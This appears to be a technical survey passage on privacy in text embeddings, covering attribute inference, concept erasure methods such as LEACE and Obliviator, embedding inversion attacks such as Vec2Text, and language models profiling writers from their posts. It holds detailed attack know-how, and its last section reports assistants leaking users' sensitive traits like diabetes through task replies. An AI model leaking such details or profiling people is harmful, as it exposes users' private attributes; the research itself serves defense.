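The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. An auditor who attacked the vectors in the second column would measure an AUC of 0.804 and might conclude that they reveal nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does, although they still separate patients with the same diagnosis. Working within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy on the main task. It added little privacy, because both methods restrict only linear classifiers and the best attackers were often not linear. On 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, most of them weakly correlated, the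 advantage for the main task was too small to pass the planned statistical test.

This reply also changes what counts as protection. If an outsider can guess a customer's gender from the rating, that customer is not protected, and may never have realised that the rating reveals gender. Stadler and colleagues make the same point about their own definition, and propose that service providers test which sensitive facts a task's label reveals and tell users.

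Other researchers accept the loss and measure it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove an attribute in small steps and track how much main-task performance falls as non-linear attackers become less able to recover the attribute. Performance fell less for representations from more capable models, which separate the attribute from other information more cleanly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a similar trade-off on all its datasets, including the biographies and the race-labelled tweets. Changing the number of dimensions removed adjusts the trade-off.

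These curves describe particular methods and attackers, so the loss of accuracy they show may be larger than necessary. In October 2026, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reported higher accuracy than Obliviator in predicting occupations at the same level of gender leakage, using vectors from GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA. A defender can compare these curves with the limit set by correlation. That limit depends only on how the task label and the attribute are distributed among the users.

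## Concept erasure: removing an attribute without an adversary

An adversary can influence an encoder only during training, but many defenders start with finished vectors, often from a published model they cannot retrain. Concept erasure works on these vectors directly, using labelled examples to compute a transformation that removes one attribute. The defender applies this transformation to every vector before release. The best-known method, LEACE, is proven to work against attackers who train a linear classifier in the usual way. For other attackers, the evidence of protection again comes from attacks that failed.

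### Removing one direction at a time

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector x by a weight and adds up the results. Write w for the list of weights and w·x for the sum. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which for an attribute with two classes works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
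2. Remove from every vector the part that lies along w:

   x ← x − (w·x / w·w) w.

3. Train a new linear classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common class.

If w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), then w·x = 10 and w·w = 25, so x becomes (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). Now w·x is zero, as it is for every other vector changed in the same way, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart. The vectors for which w·x is zero form the classifier's nullspace. Other directions may still correlate with the attribute, so the method repeats, removing one dimension each round.

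Ravfogel and colleagues first tested the method on vectors for single words. They took the 7,500 words closest to "he" and the 7,500 closest to "she" along the line between those two words, and tried to hide which group each word came from. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a neural network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0 percent. Another non-linear classifier, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, did no better than chance, so a defender who tested only with it would have wrongly concluded that the vectors no longer encoded gender.

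Ravfogel and colleagues also applied 300 rounds to BERT's vectors for the online biographies, which removed 300 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting a person's occupation fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. They state that the method does not protect against non-linear classifiers, and that it needs training data representative of the texts it will be used on.

### Making the averages equal

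Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), found that removing one direction is enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting an attribute with two classes. This direction joins the average vectors of the two classes and may differ from the direction a classifier uses.

Suppose reviewers are women or men, each gives a rating of +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The second number in each vector is the rating. The first number is the rating plus 1 for women and the rating minus 1 for men.

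| Reviewer | Original vector | After one round of nullspace projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied woman | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Dissatisfied woman | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Satisfied man | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Dissatisfied man | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

The widest-margin classifier subtracts the second number from the first, which gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. Nullspace projection removes the direction this classifier uses, but the remaining number still leaks gender. A classifier that answers "woman" only when that number is above 1 is right for three of the four kinds of reviewer. A second round of projection would remove the only direction left, which would also remove the rating. LEACE removes gender completely in one step and keeps the rating.

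The general formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

- x is the original vector, r(x) the erased one, and μ the average of all vectors.
- W is a whitening matrix. It rescales and rotates the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. In symbols, W = (Σ^½)⁺, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of numbers varies together.
- W⁺ reverses the whitening. The superscript + means the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that still exists when the vectors do not vary at all in some directions.
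- P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened vectors correlate with the attribute. An attribute with k classes has at most k − 1 such directions.

With two groups and an invertible Σ, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the groups' averages. In the example, women average (1, 0) and men (−1, 0), so δ = (2, 0) and μ = (0, 0). The two numbers have variances 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. For the satisfied woman, the first bracket is 2 and the second is 4, so her vector moves by half of δ, from (2, 1) to (1, 1).

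A simpler way to equalise the averages is to remove the part of each vector that lies along δ, which here sets the first number to zero. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one such projection protected word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and disturbed other relationships between words less. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any method that equalises the averages by a linear transformation and a shift. In the example that change is 1, versus 2 for setting the first number to zero. Both results contain the same information, so a new classifier could learn from either. The smaller change matters when a classifier trained on the original vectors has to keep working.

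### Why equal averages stop a linear attacker

Suppose an attacker gives each vector the score s = w·x + b and trains w and b to lower a loss. The usual losses are convex, which means that the loss at an average score is never higher than the average of the losses. Within each group, therefore,

average loss ≥ loss at the score w·(group average) + b.

If both groups have the same average vector, the score on the right is the same for both. The attacker would do at least as well by giving everyone that score, regardless of their vector. So no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

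Equal averages are necessary as well as sufficient. If the averages differ, an attacker who starts from the best constant predictor can lower the usual logistic loss by giving w a small component along the difference between the averages.

On BERT's vectors for the biographies, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to chance. It lowered occupation accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, a smaller loss than the 5.7 points for nullspace projection in the 2020 experiment, although the two set-ups differed. In a test on 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common class.

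The group averages are exactly equal only for the vectors used to compute the transformation. He and colleagues point out that they can differ slightly on new vectors. Averages that are equal over all biographies can also differ within a single occupation, such as nursing. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this problem, so they trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation.

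### The same average but a different spread

Suppose women's vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and men's are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), all equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. A linear attacker trained with the logistic loss learns w = 0 and gives everyone a probability of one half. But an attacker that answers "man" whenever a vector's distance from (0, 0) exceeds 2 is always right.

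The proof concerns the loss and does not rule out a straight line that predicts the attribute more accurately than chance. The line x₁ + x₂ = 2 has two of the four men on one side and everyone else on the other. Labelling only the points beyond that line "man" is right 75 percent of the time. Ordinary training does not find this line because the other two men are far on the wrong side of it, which makes the loss high. With x₁ + x₂ − 2 as the score, the average logistic loss is 1.42, about twice the constant predictor's 0.69. Similarly, a linear score can rank the groups better than chance even when their averages are equal, as He and colleagues point out. An attacker who searches for the most accurate line could therefore succeed even though LEACE's guarantee seems to rule this out.

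A neural network with two hidden units can combine this line with its mirror image, x₁ + x₂ = −2, and identify every man. Attackers commonly use small networks like this, so a privacy claim based only on LEACE is weak.

### Erasing what non-linear attackers use

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, goes beyond averages. LEACE ensures that no single number in the vector correlates with the attribute. Obliviator tries to ensure that no smooth function of the vector does either, and squared distance from the centre is one such function. It uses a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which its developers estimate as

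HSIC = (1/n²) × trace(KHLH).

Here n is the number of texts, K is a table of similarities between each pair of vectors, and L is the same kind of table for the attribute. H subtracts averages, and the trace sums the diagonal of the resulting table. HSIC is high when texts with similar vectors tend to share the attribute. For suitable measures of similarity, its value over the whole population is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent.

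In each round, a small network first learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping the output dependent on the original vectors and, if available, the main-task labels. A second calculation then rewrites the output in terms of functions that correlate with the information to keep but not with the attribute. The next round starts from that result.

Akbari and colleagues tested each erased set of vectors with ten attackers (three neural networks and seven SVMs) and counted only the best score. One experiment shows why neural attackers alone would not have been enough. When they erased gender with one four-layer network instead of the repeated steps, the neural attackers did no better than chance, but an SVM was right about 80 percent of the time. After they compressed the vectors to fewer dimensions, the neural attackers did about as well as the SVM, which shows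 that the information had been present before compression and the neural attackers had failed to learn it.

Obliviator reduced the best attacker's accuracy to close to that of always guessing the most common class. The loss in task accuracy depended on how strongly the attribute and the task label were correlated in the data used for erasure. The next table gives sentiment accuracy, in percent, on the race-labelled tweets, using vectors from DeepMoji, an encoder trained to predict emojis. The column headings give the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, and the share among sad tweets is 100% minus that figure.

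| Method | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection: before | 76 | 78 | 81 | 84 |
| Nullspace projection: after | 75 | 74 | 66 | 67 |
| Obliviator: before | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Obliviator: attacker at 65% on race | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| Obliviator: attacker at 55% on race | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Hiding race almost completely lowered accuracy by less than one point on balanced data and by 14.6 points at the strongest skew. The "before" scores rise with the skew in the 2020 experiment and fall in the Obliviator one, which suggests that only the 2020 test tweets were skewed. On test data with an 80/20 skew, no classifier could exceed 70 percent accuracy if race were completely hidden, so the 67 percent after nullspace projection is close to the limit. If Obliviator's test tweets were balanced, that limit would not apply to them, and its drop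 in accuracy would come from learning the transformation on unrepresentative data, which is the explanation Akbari and colleagues give.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* keeps HSIC as the penalty for leakage but preserves the other information through reconstruction. An encoder compresses each vector to 512 numbers, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original from those numbers and the person's true gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can drop it without making the reconstruction worse. The defender releases only the 512 numbers. The table compares the two methods on the biographies at about the same level of leakage. Obliviator's lower figure was obtained without occupation labels and its higher figure with them.

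| Model that produced the vectors | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Occupation accuracy, encoder and decoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76.3% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7 percent of the time, so some gender information remains, especially in the LLaMA vectors. The attacker in these tests was a neural network with five hidden layers, and the results come from the best of its three training runs.

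The same paper proves that erasure is complete and loses no other information if the reconstruction is perfect and the released numbers are independent of the attribute. Training on a finite sample may meet neither condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of gender, which isn't true of occupation.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still uses a linear projection, but chooses it to make the groups' whole distributions match, rather than just their averages. In the example with different spreads, no projection onto a line would make the two groups match exactly, so only removing both dimensions would hide gender completely.

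An attacker who knows a reversible transformation can undo it and recover whatever it hid. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested this with MiMiC, a method that shifts and rescales vectors so that one group's average and covariance match another's. The attribute was whether a prompt given to a Qwen model was toxic. New attackers scored 86.8 percent on the original vectors and 71.3 percent after MiMiC, which is about what the prompt's topic alone would allow. After reversing MiMiC, they scored 84.9 percent. LEACE can't be reversed in this way, because it collapses at least one dimension whenever the groups' original averages differ.

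### What perfect erasure would cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defines erasure as perfect when the released vector Z contains no information about the attribute A, whatever classifier an attacker uses. If X is the original vector and the method uses only X to compute Z, then

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A),

where I stands for information in bits. The last term can't exceed H(X | A), the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once the attribute is known. A representation that keeps u bits must therefore leak at least u − H(X | A) bits about the attribute.

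For the 1,024 reviews in the earlier example, H(X | A) is nine bits. A vector that keeps 9.5 bits leaks at least half a bit about gender, so the best possible attacker guesses it correctly at least 75 percent of the time.

In that example, pairing each woman's review with a man's reaches the limit because all the reviews are equally likely. When some reviews are more common than others, finding the best matching between the two groups is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of the best matching for two groups. The matching also requires the probability of every possible vector, but a defender with real reviews has only a sample.

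Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing an attribute so that no non-linear attacker can recover it, without destroying the rest of the vector, is computationally infeasible unless the defender knows in detail how the data was generated. They argue that a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form, which the defender could not find and remove. Obliviator's results do not refute this, because they cover only ten attackers and use vectors from ordinary language models, where there is no apparent reason for gender to be encrypted.

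### Erasure compared with adversarial training

Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with several earlier erasure methods, including adversarial scrubbing, a 2021 method that trains BERT against an adversary. On fine-tuned BERT vectors, even with the best of the earlier methods, the strongest attacker still beat guessing by 12 points for race when the task was mention detection, 13 points for race when the task was sentiment, and 14 points for gender in the biographies. The original adversarial scrubbing paper had reported a margin of 8.2 points for race on the sentiment task, using its own attacker. The margin in the newer comparison is probably larger because the attackers were stronger, although the class proportions also differed.

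Neither nullspace projection nor adversarial training consistently outperforms the other. In the FEDERATE experiments, projection hid race and gender better than a single adversary but lost more accuracy. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, however, an attacker recovered gender more often after projection than after training with three varied adversaries.

Erasure is the better choice when the representations are already computed, the defender has labels for the attribute, and the people using the vectors will train only linear classifiers. For example, a company might store BERT vectors of job applications and score them with a linear model that should not use gender. LEACE takes one calculation, always gives the same result on the same data, and leaves the encoder unchanged. It needs no main-task labels, so the same erased vectors can serve several tasks.

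Linear erasure offers no such advantage against an attacker who obtains the vectors, because that attacker can use any classifier. The non-linear methods protect better in the published tests, but, as with adversarial training, a defender still has to train several kinds of new attackers to find out what information about the attribute remains. Erasure also doesn't target attributes without labels, and any correlation between the attribute and the task limits accuracy, as it does in adversarial training.

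## Attackers that rebuild the text or need no labelled examples

The defenders so far have assumed an attacker who collects labelled vectors and trains a small classifier to predict one attribute. Newer attackers can work without labels. Some reconstruct the text from the vector and read the attribute from it. Others already have the text and use a language model to infer the writer's attributes.

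A text reconstructed from a vector can reveal no more about the writer's gender than the vector itself, so an encoder that had removed all information about gender would withstand this attack too. But an attacker who recovers the words "my husband and I waited two hours" can guess the writer's gender without any labelled vectors. The next sentence may reveal an illness or a home town, so one attack can expose many attributes, including those for which nobody trained an adversary.

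### From a set of words to whole sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered words from sentence vectors, but not their order. In one version of their attack, the attacker can run the encoder but not look inside it. The attacker encodes a large collection of public sentences and trains a network to predict each sentence's words from its vector. On 100,000 sentences from books, the network recovered words with an F1 of 0.60 from averaged BERT vectors and 0.74 from those of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Training on Wikipedia instead of other books lowered these scores only to 0.55 and 0.72. CAPE also starts from an average of BERT's token vectors, so without the noise an attacker could probably recover many of a review's words.

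Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered the word order as well. In their method, Vec2Text, a language model writes a first guess from the vector. The attacker runs the encoder on that guess, and a second model compares the resulting vector with the target and rewrites the text to bring the two closer. For 32-token Wikipedia passages, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, 40.6 percent of the reconstructions were exact, and keeping several candidate texts in each round raised this to 92.0 percent. The first three rows of the table give the results with several candidates, and the clinical notes row gives Vec2Text's reported result.

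| Encoder and text | Length in tokens | Exact reconstructions | F1 on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 92.0% | 0.99 |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages | about 32 | 60.9% | 0.96 |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages | about 81 | 8.0% | 0.84 |
| GTR-base, clinical notes | 32 | 26.0% | 0.81 |

Longer texts are much harder to rebuild exactly, and many reviews run well past 32 tokens. But an attacker doesn't need every word to infer the writer's gender. Vec2Text recovered 89.2 percent of full names in the clinical notes, where invented names replaced the real ones. A first name usually suggests a gender, although a name in a clinical note may belong to a nurse rather than the patient.

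*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the Vec2Text experiments and got similar scores. After one round of correction, the attack's BLEU score, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share, was 49.4 for GTR-base (originally 50.7) and 40.8 for OpenAI's encoder (originally 44.1). In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted the attack to newer commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it rebuilt 47.4 percent of health-related instructions and 24.5 percent of general ones, not counting differences in capitalization and spacing. They did not measure how often the attack revealed sensitive attributes, but a question about one's health can itself be sensitive.

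### Noise against reconstruction

Morris and colleagues found that adding a little Gaussian noise to each coordinate seemed to stop their own attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut the BLEU score to 13 percent of its original value, while the quality of search results fell by only 2 percent. They described this as a defence against naive attacks.

Noise hurts Vec2Text twice, as *Denoising-Aware Inversion* explains. The target vector contains noise, and so does the vector that the encoder returns for each guess. As the guess improves, the true difference between the two vectors shrinks but the noise in that difference does not, so the later corrections follow the noise. The paper's attacker first trains a network h to clean the vectors, without ever seeing a clean one. This is possible because, for Gaussian noise of known size σ on d coordinates, the expected squared error of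 the cleaned vector equals the average of

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²,

where y is the noisy vector and div h(y) measures how strongly the output follows small changes in the input. Every term depends only on noisy vectors. A network that returns y unchanged has a first term of 0 and a divergence of d, so the formula gives dσ², which is exactly the error from leaving all the noise in.

| Attack on GTR-base | BLEU (0 to 1) | F1 on words |
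|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, no noise | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors, used on noisy ones | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Vec2Text trained and used on noisy vectors | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Cleaning first, then Vec2Text | 0.49 | 0.77 |

Most of the apparent protection came from using an attacker that was not built for noise.

The result doesn't carry over to CAPE with the corrected noise. In these experiments the noise on a 768-number vector has a total length of about 0.28. At ε = 0.1, CAPE adds noise with a length of about 780 to vectors whose own length is at most 1. The differential privacy guarantee also covers reconstruction. If N texts are equally likely, the chance of naming the right one from a noisy vector is at most

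e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1).

For a million reviews, that limit is about one in a million at ε = 0.1, 0.3 percent at ε = 8 and 99.8 percent at ε = 20. So at ε = 8, the strongest setting in the FEDERATE experiments, the guarantee nearly rules out identifying the exact review but barely limits guesses about gender, because picking one text from a million takes far more information than picking one of two genders.

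Another defence multiplies every vector by a secret number. This leaves the vector's direction unchanged, so an attacker can remove the effect of the multiplication by rescaling all vectors to the same length. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes this defence and argues that any method that alters the stored vectors has limited effect, because vectors and texts remain closely tied in meaning.

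### Inverting an adversarially trained encoder

Song and Raghunathan tested their attacks on adversarially trained encoders. In one experiment, the training adversary predicted a sentence's words from its vector, much as in Coavoux and colleagues' adversarial generation. In another, it predicted the sentence's author.

The first defence reduced the inversion score by about 30 percent, and the second reduced the accuracy of identifying authors by about 80 percent. The inversion attack reached an F1 of 0.63 on one of the undefended encoders. A 30 percent cut would lower that to about 0.44, so an attacker would still recover many of the words. Hiding the words also reduced accuracy on other tasks more than hiding the author did, which is unsurprising because most tasks depend on what the text says.

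These experiments tested inversion only on encoders trained against an adversary that predicted words. Training against a gender adversary does not push an encoder to remove information about words unrelated to gender, so an attacker might still rebuild much of a review and learn about the writer's health or job. Morris and colleagues, and Elaasar and Lopes, attacked general-purpose encoders, whose vectors have to support searches on any subject. An encoder trained only to predict star ratings may keep less of the wording, with or without an adversary.

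### Vectors from an unknown encoder

Vec2Text requires the attacker to run the encoder many times. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares later attacks that need less preparation. ALGEN (2025) uses a small number of leaked vectors to learn a linear map from the victim's vectors to those of the attacker's own encoder. Zero2Text (2026) needs no leaked pairs of text and vector. It uses a language model to propose sentences and queries the victim's encoder to find which ones fit. ALGEN also needs to query the victim's encoder.

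Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed this requirement too. Their attacker has a stolen collection of vectors, knows that they came from English text, and can run a different encoder, but has no labels, no matching texts and no access to the encoder that produced the vectors.

Two encoders can give the same text completely different vectors, but texts that lie close together for one encoder tend to lie close together for the other. Vec2vec uses this shared pattern to learn to translate one encoder's vectors into the other's. Here the attacker uses adversarial training, teaching the translator to produce vectors that a classifier cannot tell from real ones. The translator also learns to preserve the distances between vectors and to return the original when it translates a vector there and back.

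To test the translation, Jha and colleagues looked for the real vector nearest to each translated one among 8,192 candidates. When they trained on a million vectors from the unknown encoder, GTE, the nearest vector belonged to the same text 92 percent of the time. This fell to 81 percent with 50,000 vectors and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker would therefore need something like a stolen database rather than one customer's reviews. Training was also unstable, so they used the best of several runs.

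They then guessed attributes without labelled examples. The attacker encodes the name of each possible attribute, such as a disease, with the known encoder and picks the names whose vectors lie closest to the translated vector. The attacker had one guess among 19 topics for tweets and ten guesses among 2,673 disease descriptions for hospital records, where one correct guess was enough. The table gives success rates in percent. "True vector" means the attacker could use the known encoder's own vector for the text.

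| Unknown → known encoder | Tweets: untranslated | Tweets: translated | Tweets: true vector | Records: untranslated | Records: translated | Records: true vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTE | 9 | 32 | 34 | 13 | 36 | 100 |
| GTR → GTE | 13 | 33 | 34 | 5 | 28 | 100 |
| GTE → GTR | 13 | 24 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 88 |
| Stella → GTE | 36 | 38 | 34 | 98 | 90 | 100 |

Translation lost almost nothing on tweets but a great deal on hospital records, where the attacker succeeded only 9 to 36 percent of the time between encoders built on different base models. Stella and GTE are both built on BERT, and their vectors are so alike that the attack worked better without translation.

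Jha and colleagues also turned translated vectors back into text. They did this for 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, and used GPT-4o to rate whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the original. Up to 80 percent were rated as doing so, depending on the pair of encoders. This standard is much easier to meet than exact recovery. One reconstruction correctly mentioned an expense report but garbled the date.

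Topics and diseases describe what these texts are about, but a review is seldom about its writer's gender, so comparing its vector with the vector for "woman" would probably reveal less. An attacker could instead train a gender classifier on labelled texts with the known encoder and apply it to the translated vectors, without needing labelled vectors from the victim's encoder. Jha and colleagues did not test this, and Barrett and colleagues' results suggest that such a classifier would work poorly unless the labelled texts resembled the stolen ones.

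### Language models that profile a writer

An attacker who has the text can infer the writer's attributes from it without using the vector. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer in 95.2 percent of cases. Its accuracy was 97.8 percent on sex and 62.5 percent on income. When one writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn", GPT-4 named Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre.

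The researchers determined the correct answers by reading each profile themselves, and the test included only attributes they were at least quite certain about. The scores therefore measure how well GPT-4 matched a careful human reader on users who had revealed something about themselves, not how often it could profile a user chosen at random.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines this attack as one in which the model stays fixed and the attacker changes only the prompt, so no training is needed.

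In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used self-reported labels from 208 Reddit users whose profile tags stated their age and sex. They removed comments that disclosed these facts directly, leaving 93,591 comments. Given each user's whole history at once, GPT-4o was right 92.1 percent of the time across the two attributes, even though seven histories were too long for it. An age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

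Khan and colleagues' method, which records the post each inferred fact came from, was right 84.6 percent of the time. It typically cited only about 3 percent of a user's posts. GPT-4o inferred the attribute 51.9 percent of the time from the cited posts alone, compared with 7.5 percent from the same number of random posts. Much of the revealing information was in a few posts, and people who write more are more likely to write such a post.

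Protecting the vector doesn't help against any of these attackers. Anything the vector reveals about the writer is already in the text, so removing gender from the vector doesn't hide it from someone who can read the text. In CAPE's setting the words stay on the phone, but many current systems send them. People type prompts into cloud chatbots. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a database of vectors and passes the matching documents to a language model as text. Zhu, He and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Entities are Created Equal* that cloud services often compute the vectors too, in which case the service receives the documents before there is any vector to protect.

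### Rewriting prompts and documents

The remaining option is to change the words before sending them. Staab and colleagues tested this with a commercial anonymisation tool that removed names, places, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86 percent to about 55. When the comments stated an attribute openly, accuracy across the tested attributes fell from 85.0 to 43.9 percent, but on the profiles that human readers found hardest, it fell only from 69.2 to 61.5. The tool removed the facts it could recognise but left dialect, habits and local knowledge.

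*Anti-adversarial Learning* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes PromptObfus, which replaces words instead of deleting them. A program on the user's computer hides every name, place and organisation it detects, plus a random share of the other words. A small language model suggests replacements, and the program discards those too close in meaning to the original. A second local model, which imitates the remote model that answers the prompt, then helps choose the replacement likely to change the answer least.

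Li, Yin and their co-workers tested PromptObfus on SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment. One attack, which they credit to the CAPE paper, tries to recover personal details from the prompt. It never succeeded, but PromptObfus replaces every detail that its detector finds, so this mostly shows that the detector worked. Another attack guesses the original words from context. It succeeded 30.4 percent of the time when PromptObfus had also hidden 30 percent of the other words. The best sentiment accuracy, 84.8 percent, was 2.75 percent below that of the original text and came from hiding only 10 percent of those words, so a user can't get both results at once. Neither attack tests whether a model like GPT-4 could infer the writer's age from the remaining wording.

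Zhu and colleagues' method, TRIP-RAG, rewrites stored documents. For each name, place or similar detail, it estimates how much replacing it with a general description would improve privacy, and how much harder the document would become to find and use. It then replaces the details that carry high privacy risk and are of little use. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the method, can read the stored documents or query the system, and tries to work out the original details from context. They report protection comparable to replacing every detail, while the share of relevant documents that a search finds falls by less than 35 percent from its level with the original text. However, replacing every detail is a modest standard, given what GPT-4 inferred from anonymised comments in 2023.

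Telling a model to be discreet has a similar weakness. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that write to hotels, colleagues and others on a user's behalf. The assistant's memory contained records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble, that it did not need to reveal for the task. The attacker, another language model, saw only the incoming request and the reply, and had three guesses. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the reply named the attribute, then the percentage in which the attacker inferred it.

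| Assistant | Ordinary instructions: named / inferred | Told to protect privacy: named / inferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3 / 40.8 | 0.0 / 25.2 |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1 / 26.1 | 0.9 / 16.2 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7 / 19.4 | 0.0 / 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0 / 55.7 | 2.9 / 27.4 |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2 / 61.3 | 14.7 / 37.4 |

Huang and colleagues sampled five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute, so the leak rate for a single reply would be lower than the reported rate. They also subtracted the rate at which the attacker named the attribute when the memory held no sensitive records, so lucky guesses don't explain the results.

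With the privacy instruction, three of the assistants almost never named the attribute, but they still revealed it through details. For example, an assistant booking a room for a user with diabetes might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. Asking only whether the room has a refrigerator would meet the need without revealing the condition. The instruction reduced the share of replies that met all the task's requirements by at most 2.3 percentage points.
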